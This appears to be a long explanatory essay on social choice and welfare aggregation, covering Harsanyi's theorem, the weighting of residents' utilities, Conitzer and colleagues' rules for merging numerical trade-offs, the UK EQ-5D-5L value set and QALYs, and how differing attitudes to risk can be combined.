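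Grades such as "good" and "poor" may also offer a way round comparisons, but only if residents mean roughly the same thing by them. Ranking programmes by their median grade satisfies all five of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. But if residents' standards may differ widely, the grades carry no more information than rankings do, and a close relative of Arrow's result applies (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider richer, comparable information about utility the most promising escape from Arrow's theorem, but this information is difficult to get.

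### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, started from choices between gambles. His theorem assumes that each person's preferences satisfy *expected utility theory*, and so do society's. This means that they can compare any two gambles and that their comparisons never form a cycle. Mixing the same chance of some third result into two gambles does not change which one they prefer. And no result is so bad that they would refuse even the tiniest chance of it in exchange for something better. (The British participants who rejected any policy that carried a risk of death seem to break this last requirement.)

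The remaining assumption is the Pareto principle, applied to gambles before anyone knows how they will turn out. If everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does society, and if somebody also finds it better, society finds it better. From these assumptions it follows that social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

Here W is society's utility, U₁ to Uₙ are the utilities of the *n* individuals, the weights a₁ to aₙ are all positive, and b is a constant that does not affect any choice.

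*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof for two people that needs very little mathematics. Ana and Ben each have a utility of 0 for their worst outcome and 1 for their best. Social utility is 0 when both get their worst outcome and 1 when both get their best. We want to find the social utility of an outcome that gives Ana 0.6 and Ben 0.3.

The city could use a coin toss in two ways. In the first, heads gives Ana 0.6 and Ben 0.3, and tails gives both their worst. In the second, heads gives Ana 0.6 and Ben his worst, and tails gives Ana her worst and Ben 0.3. Either way, Ana has an even chance of 0.6 or 0, and Ben has an even chance of 0.3 or 0. Both are indifferent between the two gambles, so by the Pareto principle society is too. Since society also follows expected utility, the two gambles have the same average social utility. So the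 social utility of Ana at 0.6 with Ben at 0.3 equals that of Ana at 0.6 with Ben at 0, plus that of Ana at 0 with Ben at 0.3.

To find the first of these parts, let *w* be the social utility when Ana gets her best and Ben his worst. For Ana, a certain utility of 0.6 is as good as a 60% chance of her best and a 40% chance of her worst. Ben gets his worst either way, so society is indifferent too, and the social utility is 0.6*w*. By the same reasoning, Ben's part is 0.3*v*, where *v* is the social utility when he gets his best and Ana her worst. The total is the weighted sum 0.6*w* + 0.3*v*.

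The proof requires the city to consider any combination of outcomes for Ana and Ben, including some that no real programme could produce. The economist Peter Diamond objected that society might care about giving each person a fair chance, which the proof does not allow. The theorem also does not cover people whose caution does not fit expected utility theory.

Everyone must also agree on the probabilities. Suppose the new treatment will help either heart patients or diabetics. Ana cares only about heart patients and is sure they will benefit, while Ben cares only about diabetics and is equally sure that they will. They both support the treatment, but only because they disagree about the facts. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, show that if two people differ in both their utilities and their probabilities, and agree about at least one pair of options, no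 society can satisfy all of the theorem's conditions. The city avoids this problem only as long as its residents accept the same forecasts.

### Where the weights come from

The proof does not determine *w*, the social value of giving Ana everything and Ben nothing, so somebody has to decide it.

The gap matters when the city applies the formula. If Ana's and Ben's totals are treated as their expected utilities, the pipes win with equal weights, as before, by 12.9 to 12.5. If all of Ana's utilities are then multiplied by ten, she would still make the same choices, including between gambles, so the new numbers describe her just as well. But vaccination now wins, with 75 + 5 = 80 against 54 + 7.5 = 61.5 for the pipes. Cutting Ana's weight to a tenth would restore the original decision. "Equal weights" therefore has no meaning until somebody has fixed the scales, and nobody can fix them from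 data on each resident's own preferences.

Harsanyi knew this in 1955. Mongin and Pivato note that he accepted at the time that different observers would weight people differently. They regret that he later chose scales to make the weights equal, a step that none of the theorem's assumptions supports. He also drew a parallel with probability. Consistent decision-makers act as if they had assigned a probability to every event, even when they lack the evidence for objective probabilities, and a consistent society likewise acts as if it had compared people's utilities. The parallel is fair and shows that the city will have weights, but it doesn't establish what those weights should be.

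His other, more ambitious argument is the *impartial observer theorem*, which concerns an observer who has an equal chance of becoming any resident and taking on that resident's tastes. The observer's expected utility is the average of the residents' utilities, so everyone counts equally. But the observer has to compare being Ana under vaccination with being Ben with new pipes, which is the comparison the city was missing. Observers with different attitudes to risk can also reach different social rankings.

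Designers often rescale everyone's utilities to run from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best. Ana's score for the pipes becomes 0.25 and Ben's score for the treatment 0.08, so the pipes win by 1.25 to 1. This method assumes that the distance between best and worst matters equally for everyone. With only two programmes, it just counts how many residents prefer each, because every resident gives one programme 1 and the other 0. A parent whose child drinks from a lead pipe then counts for no more than a neighbour with a faint preference for vaccination. One can defend this as giving each person an equal say, as in an election, but it is still a choice to put equal say above equal concern for what people stand to lose.

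Rescaling also lets irrelevant options affect the result again. Suppose the city adds a fourth programme that has no chance of winning, which Ben rates at 0 and Ana at 5. Ben's scale now stretches from 0 to 7.5, which raises his score for vaccination from 0 to 0.67, and vaccination beats the pipes by 1.67 to 1.25. An official who chooses the options could add one deliberately to get this result. The city could prevent this by measuring everyone against a fixed list of outcomes, from the worst life imaginable to the best, but someone would have to decide what goes on the list.

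### Do these utilities measure welfare?

Harsanyi believed that his theorem gave a new foundation to utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total welfare. Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that the numbers the theorem adds up describe choices between gambles and may not measure welfare.

In the earlier example, Ana's utility function is the square root of the number of healthy years. On that scale, 750 healthy years lie exactly halfway between none and 3,000. She may think the first 750 years do as much good as the next 2,250, or she may think every year does equal good but dislike gambling. She would make the same choices in both cases, so we cannot tell from her choices which is true.

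The difference matters when the city shares out benefits. Suppose one plan gives two residents 5 units of welfare each, while another gives one of them 10 and the other none. Total welfare is the same, but if each resident's utility is the square root of their welfare, total utility is 4.47 under the equal plan and 3.16 under the unequal one. The city would favour the equal plan because its residents are cautious about gambles, which is not an obvious reason to favour equality.

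Gustafsson and Kowalczyk find that Harsanyi's theorem has an important implication even if Sen is right. If welfare is comparable between people, and it makes no difference who has which level of it, then everyone's utility must depend on welfare in the same way. The right attitude to risks with one's own welfare is then also the right attitude to inequality between people. The British participants typically required better odds for society than for themselves. If that difference is real, no weighting can both fit their answers and meet all of Harsanyi's conditions.

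Sen never questioned the mathematics of Harsanyi's theorem. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), he considered it "primarily a representation theorem", and economists who already disliked utilitarianism tended to accept his criticism without examining it further. Mongin and Pivato, who are more careful, agree that Harsanyi's assumptions don't prove that the utilities measure welfare, but point out that the utilities may still measure it.

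In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Hilary Greaves gives the best reply, which is that "welfare" may never have had a precise scale for Harsanyi to get wrong. Someone who says that one cubic box is twice as big as another might mean its width, the area of a face or its volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. Greaves argues that talk of welfare was similarly vague before decision theory. Harsanyi could then choose the scale on which a gamble's value is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' values, and show that utilitarianism is true on that scale.

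Other scales also depend on assumptions. Health economists sometimes ask how many years in poor health are worth one year in good health, which assumes that welfare adds up over a life. They also ask how many people's small gains are worth one person's large gain, which assumes that welfare adds up across people.

I find Greaves's reply persuasive about the word, but the city also needs a reason to count one of Ana's points as much as one of Ben's, and a scale chosen for convenience cannot be that reason.

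### What the theorems rule out and permit

Arrow's theorem rules out any general method of turning rankings alone into a social ranking that meets his five conditions. For a city that accepts Harsanyi's assumptions, his theorem also rules out any method that isn't a weighted sum of residents' utilities. Judging programmes only by the worst-off resident satisfies the conditions in *Welfarist Control Design*, but it is not such a sum, so a city that used it would have to give up either expected utility or the Pareto principle for gambles. The same goes for a priority on safety that no benefit can outweigh.

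A weighted sum remains possible with any positive weights, and the city may not need to know them exactly. Sen has long favoured partial comparisons. Even without exact weights, we can judge that Nero's enjoyment of the fire of Rome did not make up for everyone else's losses. If only Ana and Ben are affected, the treatment can never come first, because both prefer the pipes. The pipes also rank above vaccination as long as one of Ana's points counts for less than about 1.19 of Ben's. The city could publish that threshold and let residents debate whether Ana's points should count for more or less than that.

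## Can many people's numerical trade-offs be merged without contradiction?

Residents could state their trade-offs as numbers, as in the earlier example of trash and gasoline, instead of debating whose points should count for more. Arrow's theorem does not apply directly, because these answers are amounts, not rankings. The city could take the median answer if there are two activities, but with three, the medians can contradict one another even when each resident's answers are consistent.

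In 2015 Conitzer and colleagues gave an example with three voters, who compare clearing forest, using gasoline and producing trash.

| | Gallons as bad as one unit of forest | Bags as bad as one gallon | Bags as bad as one unit of forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Voter 2 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Voter 3 | 200 | 3 | 600 |
| *Median* | 200 | 2 | 300 |

Each voter is consistent. The first thinks that losing a unit of forest is as bad as 100 gallons and that a gallon is as bad as two bags, so losing the unit of forest is as bad as 200 bags. But the first two medians together imply that losing a unit of forest is as bad as 400 bags, while the third median is 300. A plan that saved one unit of forest but produced 350 more bags of trash would be worthwhile at 400 and a mistake at 300.

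The median is still a good starting point. If voters prefer figures closer to their own, it wins a majority against any other figure, as in the vote on how much to spend on pipes. Nobody can then improve the result for themselves by exaggerating, as they could if the city took the mean. Conitzer and his colleagues therefore looked for a rule that stays close to the medians but always gives consistent figures.

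### Measuring the distance from the votes

Their *distance-based rules* select the consistent set of figures with the smallest total distance from the votes. In the linear version, the distance between two figures is the ordinary difference. For the three voters, this gives 200 gallons, 1.5 bags and 300 bags, with a total distance of 602.5. The set 200, 2 and 400 has a total of 702, because moving the last figure by 100 bags adds much more distance than moving the middle one by half a bag.

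The penalty for changing a voter's figures depends on the units. Suppose the voters measure forest in units 10,000 times smaller, so that the first voter's figures become 0.01, 2 and 0.02. The voters' views are the same, but the gasoline–trash figures are now the largest, and changing them carries the largest penalty. The linear rule now gives 0.015, 2 and 0.03, as Conitzer and colleagues showed in 2016. Changing the unit for forest has raised the trade-off between gasoline and trash from 1.5 to 2. Asking how much forest is as bad as a gallon of gasoline, instead of the reverse, can also change the result.

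The logarithmic rule avoids both problems by measuring the difference between logarithms, so only ratios matter. On this scale, 100 is as far from 200 as 1 is from 2. Changing units multiplies the votes and the result by the same number, so their ratios stay the same. Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition, which lets a computer find the best figures quickly. *A Better Algorithm for Societal Tradeoffs* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2019) gives a faster method for problems with thousands of activities.

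For the three voters, however, the logarithmic rule doesn't give a single answer. The medians of 200 gallons and 2 bags per gallon imply 400 bags per unit of forest, which is 4/3 of the median of 300. We can remove the contradiction by lowering the first figure, lowering the second or raising the third. Each change moves a figure away from two voters and towards one, so changing any of the three by a given ratio adds the same amount to the total distance. Every consistent set with 150 to 200 gallons, 1.5 to 2 bags per gallon and 300 to 400 bags per unit of forest therefore has the same total distance, the natural logarithm of 36, or about 3.58. Since these sets include values both above and below 350 bags, the planner still doesn't know whether to accept 350 bags of trash to save the forest.

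Ties can even leave open which of two harms is worse. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the medians make gasoline twice as bad as trash, trash four times as bad as deforestation, and gasoline twice as bad as deforestation. Their solution makes gasoline half as bad as trash, although two of the three voters called it twice as bad. But another set of figures, which keeps gasoline twice as bad as trash, has the same total distance. With many voters and widely spread answers, ties usually shrink to a narrow range, because even a small change in a figure moves it past some voters' answers and changes the total distance.

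### Why logarithms, and why the median?

Conitzer and his colleagues proved that the logarithmic rule is the only one that meets four conditions:

- The total score is a sum over voters, with every voter treated alike.
- It is also a sum over pairs of activities, with every pair treated alike.
- When there are only two activities, the result is the median.
- Changing the units does not change the score for any pair.

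The third condition excludes an attractive alternative, the *geometric mean*, which multiplies the *n* voters' figures together and takes the *n*th root. For the three voters it gives about 181.7 gallons, 1.82 bags and 330.2 bags. These figures are consistent, as geometric means of consistent votes always are. They also don't depend on the units, and they fall within the logarithmic rule's range of ties. But if the third voter changed the answer for gasoline from 3 bags to 3,000, the geometric mean would rise tenfold while the median stayed at 2. The median rule protects against extreme votes, but it doesn't always give a single answer. With three or more activities, that protection may be incomplete, and the 2016 paper leaves open whether voters could gain by misreporting their views.

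Treating every pair alike gives power to whoever draws up the list of activities. Suppose an official lists gasoline for cars and gasoline for trucks separately, and everyone agrees that a gallon is equally bad in both. Each comparison with gasoline now counts twice, while the forest–trash comparison counts once. The smallest change that removes the contradiction is then to the forest–trash figure alone, so the rule gives 200, 2 and 400, with no tie. Listing forest twice gives 200, 1.5 and 300, and listing trash twice gives 150, 2 and 300. The official can therefore choose any of the three extreme answers without changing a vote.

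The logarithmic rule also has a statistical justification. Suppose a true trade-off exists and each voter reports it with random error, so that an answer twice or half the true value is half as likely as an exact one. The rule then finds the values that would make the votes most likely. This argument supports using the rule to estimate a measurable quantity, such as the carbon dioxide from a gallon of gasoline. It gives little support when people disagree about how much forests matter, because there may be no true value to estimate. The model also treats the errors in a voter's three answers as independent, so it would normally produce voters who contradict themselves, unlike the three voters in the example.

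### Splitting gasoline into two attributes

People may find it hard to compare gasoline with trash directly. Conitzer and his colleagues suggested in 2015 that people could first break an activity down into attributes, such as its effects on global warming and on dependence on imported energy. This can make comparisons easier, and a few attributes may cover many activities, but it can also change the result.

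Suppose three voters agree that one unit of gasoline adds one unit of warming and one unit of energy dependence. The first thinks the warming is as bad as 2 units of trash and the dependence as bad as 1. The second swaps those numbers, and the third puts both at 1. The median is 1 for each effect, so adding the medians makes a unit of gasoline as bad as 2 units of trash. But if the city asks the same voters about gasoline directly, they answer 3, 3 and 2, and the median is 3. A policy that saved a unit of gasoline but created 2.5 units of trash would pass if the city asked about gasoline directly and fail if it added the medians.

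An official who knew roughly what people thought could therefore pick the list of attributes that gave the answer they preferred. A list fixed in advance may leave out something that matters to some voters, but letting voters add attributes may produce duplicates.

The arithmetic mean avoids this paradox. The mean for each attribute is 4/3, and the two add up to 8/3, which is also the mean of the totals 3, 3 and 2. But the arithmetic mean fails when trade-offs have to be multiplied. The three voters' means for forest, gasoline and trash are 200, 2 and about 367, when the third should be 200 times 2, or 400. The geometric mean multiplies correctly but doesn't add correctly, giving 2.52 for the two attributes together and 2.62 for gasoline as a whole.

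One way to keep the arithmetic mean consistent is to measure everything against a single yardstick. If the three voters state everything in bags of trash, the means are 367 bags for a unit of forest and 2 for a gallon of gasoline, so a unit of forest is as bad as about 183 gallons. With gallons as the yardstick, the figure would have been 200, so the result depends on the yardstick. Health economists have used this method on a national scale, with a year in full health as the yardstick.

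### How Britain puts a number on health

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses whether the public health service should pay for new treatments. Patients describe their health in a questionnaire, the EQ-5D-5L, by choosing one of five levels of difficulty in each of five areas: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. A *value set* converts each of the 3,125 combinations of levels into a number, where 1 is full health, 0 is as bad as being dead, and negative numbers are worse than being dead. Multiplying this number by the years spent in that state gives *quality-adjusted life years*, or QALYs. Five years at 0.6 make 3 QALYs, the same as three years in full health.

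The numbers come from the general public, not from patients. *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026) presents the newest UK set, based on interviews with 1,200 adults. Each participant valued ten health states in 2023, according to *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, a summary from the health economics society ISPOR. The interviewers used a *time trade-off*, asking how many years of life each person would give up to avoid poor health. If someone considers ten years in a given state as good as six in full health, that person's value for the state is 0.6.

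The interviews covered 102 states, with an average of about 118 answers for each. Rowen and colleagues left out answers that participants said they would reconsider, and used a statistical model to estimate average values for all 3,125 states. Most of the official numbers therefore describe states that no participant valued. The worst possible state has a value of −0.567, close to the −0.594 in the previous set, which researchers built from interviews in the early 1990s.

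NICE requires the new set in its standard analyses for adults in evaluations that start after 27 August 2026 (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, *EQ-5D population norms for England*, 2026). Researchers recalculated 39 past decisions using the new set, and NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) reports the results. The cost per QALY fell by a median of 12% for cancer medicines. It rose by a median of 59% for medicines that do not prolong life and treat conditions other than cancer, such as migraine and psoriasis. A 59% rise would take a medicine from £20,000 to £31,800 per QALY, for example.

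The main reason is that people in the new study were less willing to give up years of life to avoid poor health. Suppose the value of a painful condition rises from 0.5 to 0.65, and its value with treatment rises from 0.8 to 0.85. Even if the treatment works as well as before, ten years of it now gain 2 QALYs instead of 3, while an equally unchanged medicine that gives somebody two more years with the untreated condition gains 1.3 QALYs instead of 1.

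In *The EQ-5D-5L*, a page of questions and answers, NICE explains that the difference also reflects a new questionnaire and better methods, so it doesn't by itself show that the public has changed its mind. Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, an article for the drug industry's British trade body, reports a similar pattern in 71 appraisals and warns that patients could lose access to some medicines. The trade body has an interest in higher values for its members' products, but its findings on the direction of the change agree with NICE's.

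Even two recent value sets can give different scores to people in very bad health. Cheng and her colleagues applied the new UK set and an earlier set for England to the same 7,169 people's answers. The average scores were almost identical, at 0.891 and 0.885. But among people who described their health as very bad, the averages were 0.243 under the UK set and 0.313 under the English one. The overall averages hide this gap because most people are in fairly good health.

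### The mean person and the middle person

Each official number comes from a wide range of answers. Devlin, Shah and Buckingham (2017), in *What is the Normative Basis for Selecting the Measure of ‘Average’ Preferences*, discuss a state that involves severe pain, severe difficulty with usual activities and milder problems in the other three areas. Among 443 people in the UK, the mean value for this state was 0.38, the median was 0.50 and the most common answer was 1.00, the same as full health. Restoring somebody from this state to full health for ten years would gain 6.2 QALYs by the mean, 5 by the median and none by the most common answer.

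The mean reflects how strongly people feel. This suits cost–benefit analysis, which adds up what a change is worth to everyone affected. The median reflects only how many people are above or below a figure, which is closer to a vote. Devlin and colleagues describe a 1985 survey on the value of preventing a death, in which one question gave a mean of £1.43 million and a median of £500,000. The researchers who ran it worried that using the mean would let a minority impose its preferences on "an unwilling majority", and suggested that democracy might justify using the median.

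A few extreme answers can pull the mean a long way. In one version of the time trade-off, some people disliked very severe states so much that their values approached minus infinity, which would have dominated the mean. Researchers commonly limit this by designing the interview so that no answer can fall below −1. That limit determines how much influence those people have on the national average. Devlin and her colleagues conclude that the choice between averages is an ethical one that data alone cannot settle.

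Schneider (2021), in *Social tariffs and democratic choice*, explains why the case against the mean is stronger for health values than for cost–benefit analysis in general. In cost–benefit analysis, each person values their own gain, and the total measures the benefit to those people. A value set applies the public's average to a patient who may see things quite differently, so maximising QALYs does not maximise welfare as patients judge it. Schneider also treats differences between answers as real disagreement rather than errors that cancel out. In older British data on a state with extreme pain and no other problems, the mean was 0.24, but 58% of the 735 people wanted a higher value.

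The median creates a different problem once there are several states. In Schneider's example, three people value two states as follows:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Person 2 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Person 3 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| *Median* | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| *Mean* | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Two of the three people prefer the first state, yet the second has the higher median. The second also has the higher mean, but the reason for that is clear. The third person's preference for it (0.64) is stronger than the other two people's preferences for the first state combined (0.32). The mean is also more practical for calculating QALY gains, which are differences between two values, because the difference between two means always equals the average of the differences that individuals would report. The difference between two medians can have the opposite sign from the median of the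 individual differences, as it does here.

The mean is therefore more workable for a system that has to add and subtract values across thousands of states. It still depends on an interpersonal comparison, because it puts everyone on the same scale from being dead to full health, much as rescaling did with Ana's and Ben's utilities. Cheng and colleagues note that recent critics have questioned whether these interviews can support such comparisons.

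### Keeping the disagreement visible

Schneider proposes combining people's decisions instead of their values. An agency would calculate a treatment's cost per QALY using each participant's values, and approve the treatment if it was cost-effective in most of these calculations.

The two methods can give opposite results. Suppose the health service will pay up to £30,000 per QALY, and a £16,500 medicine gives a patient one year in full health instead of one year in the severe state discussed by Devlin and her colleagues. With the mean value of 0.38 for that state, the medicine gains 0.62 QALYs and costs about £26,600 per QALY, so the health service approves it. But at least half of the participants valued the state at 0.50 or more. By their values, the medicine costs at least £33,000 per QALY, so it cannot win a majority vote.

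Voting makes the disagreement easy to see but, as Schneider acknowledges, ignores how strongly people feel. It also requires a full set of values for every participant, and the standard interviews collect only ten answers from each. This is becoming less of a problem. In *Exploring health preference heterogeneity in the UK*, Schneider (2024) used an online survey to produce a personal value set for each of 874 people, although they were not a representative sample. With data like these, an agency could base its decision on the mean and publish the share of people whose own values would have led to the opposite decision.

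## Can different attitudes to risk be combined?

A value set averages people's views of results that are certain. Most of the city's choices also involve risk, and residents differ in how much they will accept. Ignoring those differences can lead the city to choose a plan that every resident opposes, but respecting them can lead it to choose a plan that is sure to turn out worse than another. The philosopher Simon Blessenohl described this dilemma in *Risk attitudes and social choice* (2020).

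### Two plans and one coin

Suppose two more residents, Ann and Bob, need treatment, and the city can measure their resulting welfare in units that mean the same for both. Ann is cautious and would rather have 4 units for certain than toss a coin for 10 or nothing. Bob likes risk and would rather toss the coin than have 5.5 units for certain. The city has two plans whose results depend on the same fair coin.

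| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Ann 4, Bob 10 | Ann 4, Bob 0 |
| Plan B | Ann 10, Bob 5.5 | Ann 0, Bob 5.5 |

Ann and Bob both prefer plan A, which gives Ann her certain 4 units and Bob his coin toss. But if the coin lands heads, plan A leaves one person with 10 units and the other with 4, while plan B leaves them with 10 and 5.5. If it lands tails, plan A leaves them with 4 and 0, while plan B leaves them with 5.5 and 0. If it doesn't matter who gets which amount, plan B turns out better however the coin lands.

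The case brings three principles into conflict:

- *The Pareto principle for gambles*: if everyone prefers one plan before the toss, it is the better plan.
- *Statewise dominance*: if one plan's result is better however chance turns out, it is the better plan.
- *Anonymity*: exchanging two people's welfare levels makes a result neither better nor worse.

Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, uses a more symmetrical version of Blessenohl's case, in which the certain amount is the same for both people and exactly halfway between the gamble's two results. With a certain amount of 5, one plan gives Ann the 5 and Bob the toss, and the other does the reverse. Under both plans, the two people's levels are 10 and 5 on heads, and 5 and 0 on tails. An impartial city should therefore be indifferent, although Ann and Bob both prefer the first plan. If Ann's certain amount is lowered to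 4 and Bob's is raised to 5.5, the total under the plan they both prefer is 1.5 units lower than under the other plan, whichever way the coin lands.

Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities avoids the conflict, but only by giving up anonymity. Suppose Ann's utility is the square root of her welfare as a fraction of 10 units, and Bob's is the square of his. With equal weights, plan A has an expected total of 1.13 and plan B 0.80. Plan A also has the higher total after the toss, by 1.63 to 1.30 on heads and by 0.63 to 0.30 on tails. But Ann's 4 units count as 0.63 and Bob's 5.5 units as 0.30, because Ann is cautious and Bob is not.

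### Whether attitudes should matter when nothing is uncertain

Cibinel calls this kind of theory the *Risk-Priority View*. People may dislike it because it makes who gets a benefit depend on attitudes to risk, even when the decision involves no risk. In Cibinel's example, 10 units of welfare have a utility of 10 for a person who is neutral about risk, and 2 units have a utility of 2. For a cautious person, the utilities are 8 and 3. If the city has one treatment, then under this view the neutral person gets it if it is worth 10 units, and the cautious person gets it if it is worth only 2.

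A defender could reply that the two people might agree to this in advance. Cautious people care most about not ending up very badly off, so they might give up some priority in good times for more in bad times, and bold people might accept the opposite exchange. This is a reasonable defence of a long-term arrangement, but it is less convincing to a patient who needs the larger treatment today and never made such an agreement.

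In *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each*, Cibinel (2022) offers a way out of Blessenohl's dilemma based on the complaints individuals could make. We can apply the idea to Ann and Bob. If the coin lands tails, Bob gets nothing under plan A, but he wanted that gamble. Under plan B, Ann gets nothing from a gamble she would have refused, so her complaint is stronger. If it lands heads, Bob could complain under plan B that the city denied him a toss he wanted and would have won. Under plan A, both get the prospect they preferred. Plan B's results may therefore be worse, even though its welfare levels are higher.

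This reply gives up the idea that welfare levels alone determine how good a result is. The city would also have to know how each person came to be well or badly off, which a record of healthy years does not show. Cibinel acknowledges that the account needs additions before it can rank every option, and one of them would have to limit how much a person's consent can excuse. Cibinel rejects the extreme rule that only unanimous preferences count, because if everyone preferred a gamble and it left them all in misery, the rule would rank that result above the comfortable result of a safe plan that nobody wanted.

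The 2024 paper proves that any theory that respects unanimous preferences between gambles, satisfies dominance and allows for different attitudes to risk has at least one of two drawbacks. Either those attitudes affect who gets priority when there is no risk, or two results may not count as equally good even when every person has the same welfare in both.

One could instead argue that Ann and Bob are not both reasonable, because everyone should maximise their average welfare. Ann would then be wrong to refuse the toss, which gives 5 units on average, and Bob would be wrong to refuse 5.5 units for certain. Greaves's defence of Harsanyi suggests a milder version, in which welfare has no precise scale until we derive one from people's choices between gambles. In that case, the numbers in the table do not measure welfare.

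Cibinel objects with an example. Suppose someone who cares only about a stranger's welfare could learn either that the stranger likes risk and is in more pain, or that the stranger dislikes risk and is in less. If attitudes to risk help determine the scale of welfare, the two pieces of news will be equally good in some cases. But the news of less pain seems better whatever the stranger thinks about gambling. Cibinel does not consider this a conclusive refutation, but it is a good reason to keep welfare and attitudes to risk separate.

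### The same conflict with one person

Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020), in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, show that the problem arises even without weighing Ann against Bob. It appears as soon as a planner asks how well off one person is, if that person might have either of two attitudes to risk. They wanted to know how to plan for future generations whose preferences nobody knows yet.

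They keep dominance, and they use a person's own preferences to judge which of two gambles is better for that person. They replace anonymity with the assumption that attitudes to risk are irrelevant when there is no risk, so two people are equally well off if they rank outcomes without risk in the same way and receive the same outcome for certain.

The proof compares a coin toss for 10 units or nothing with 2.5 units for certain. Ann, who has the square-root utility from before, finds the two equally good, while Bob strictly prefers the toss. If both face the toss, they will be equally well off whether it lands heads or tails, so by dominance they are equally well off before it lands. They are also equally well off if both get 2.5 units for certain. Since the two options are equally good for Ann, they must be equally good for Bob, which contradicts his preference.

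This is more general than Blessenohl's dilemma because it involves no inequality and no trade-off between people's welfare. A version for groups holds even if the city follows unanimous preferences only when everyone is sure to end up equally well off. Fleurbaey and Zuber examine what happens if a planner gives up each principle in turn.

*Giving up dominance* lets the planner replace each gamble with the certain amount that the person finds equally good. Plan A then wins, because its amounts are 4 for Ann and about 7.1 for Bob, compared with 2.5 and 5.5 for plan B. But the method can produce strange comparisons. In one example, a cautious person has an even chance of an income of 10,000 or 40,000, and a risk-neutral person has an even chance of 9,000 or 37,000. The cautious person will have more money in either case. But because the cautious person has a square-root utility, their gamble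 is worth only 22,500 for certain, while the other person's is worth 23,000, so the method counts the cautious person as worse off.

A government that used this measure might plan an education programme to make future people less cautious, at their expense. The programme would raise the measured value of their gambles but leave them poorer whatever happened. Once the government knew the outcome, it would want to cancel the programme, and it could have predicted this from the start. Fleurbaey and Zuber consider this the least appealing option.

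The planner can *weaken respect for preferences* by respecting only how people rank results that are certain. The planner can then use one utility function for everyone who ranks those results the same way. If that function is risk-neutral, plan B wins by 10.5 to 9. This overrules Ann and Bob, and the planner might expose very cautious people to large risks while counting them as well off. The planner also has to choose the shared function, and Fleurbaey and Zuber know of no theory for judging which functions are reasonable.

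*Letting attitudes matter without risk* keeps each person's own utility function, but the planner must decide how to scale it. Fleurbaey and Zuber suggest a scale on which caution is a burden, so a cautious person who has been lucky still counts as worse off than an equally lucky bold person. They regard this and the shared utility function as the two reasonable options.

### Averaging the attitudes themselves

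To reach a shared attitude to risk, the city could average its residents' attitudes. Dietrich (2022) proposes this in *Welfare vs. Utility* and calls it *risk-impartial utilitarianism*. Dietrich argues that Harsanyi's version of utilitarianism makes society neutral towards risks to welfare, and so overrules people who are not neutral. Under Dietrich's proposal, the city would choose cautious policies if its residents were cautious on average.

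To average these attitudes, the city has to separate them from welfare, which it can't do from people's choices alone. Dietrich also assumes that a person's attitude to risks in welfare is the same at every level of welfare. For example, if an even chance of 1 or 2 units of welfare is as good as 1.4 for certain, then an even chance of 2 or 3 units must be as good as 2.4. A single number can then describe each person's attitude, and the city can average those numbers.

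The British experiment on life satisfaction weakly supports this assumption. In personal decisions, the median ratio of losses to gains was the same wherever on the scale the gamble started. A constant attitude to risk would produce that pattern if equal steps in life satisfaction were equal steps in welfare. But the experiment used coarse steps, and the median can stay the same even if some people's attitudes change along the scale.

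If society applies the average attitude to risk to total welfare, it will choose plan B even though Ann and Bob both prefer plan A. This holds whatever the average attitude is, because total welfare is higher under plan B on both heads (15.5 rather than 14) and tails (5.5 rather than 4). The proposal satisfies dominance and anonymity but violates the Pareto principle for gambles.

A different kind of average would not solve this. Hayashi (2020), in *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?*, considers requiring society to become more cautious when its members do, and to follow their unanimous preferences between gambles. Together, these requirements imply that, as long as people's rankings of guaranteed outcomes stay the same, society's ranking of gambles always matches that of one particular person. A city that insisted on both would adopt one resident's attitude to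 risk and ignore everyone else's.

As with forest and gasoline, the average also depends on which way round the city states the ratio. Suppose one resident gives losses twice as much weight as gains, and another gives them half as much. The ratios of loss weight to gain weight are 2 and 0.5, with a mean of 1.25, so the city appears slightly cautious. If the city divides gain weight by loss weight instead, the ratios are 0.5 and 2. The mean is still 1.25, but the city now appears slightly bold. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases, which is neutral.

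### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Ann and Bob agree that the coin is fair. Unanimity matters less when people support the same act only because they differ in both what they expect and what they want. The economist Philippe Mongin called this *spurious unanimity*.

In the earlier example, a treatment will help either heart patients or diabetics. Suppose Ana counts the treatment as a gain of 10 if it helps heart patients, but as a loss of 12 if it helps diabetics, because it would then take money from heart clinics. Ben's numbers are the other way round. Ana thinks there is a 90% chance that heart patients will benefit, and Ben thinks there is a 90% chance that diabetics will. Each expects a gain of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 12, or 7.8, so both support the treatment. But whatever happens, one of them will gain 10 and the other will lose 12.

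If Ana and Ben shared a forecast, at most one of them would support the treatment, and at even odds neither would. If they cared about the same patients, their different forecasts would lead them to disagree about the treatment. They agree only because their disagreement about the forecast happens to offset their disagreement about which patients matter, so the city has good reason to give their agreement little weight. Cibinel therefore limits the Pareto principle to people who have the same evidence, which excludes Ana and Ben but not Ann and Bob.

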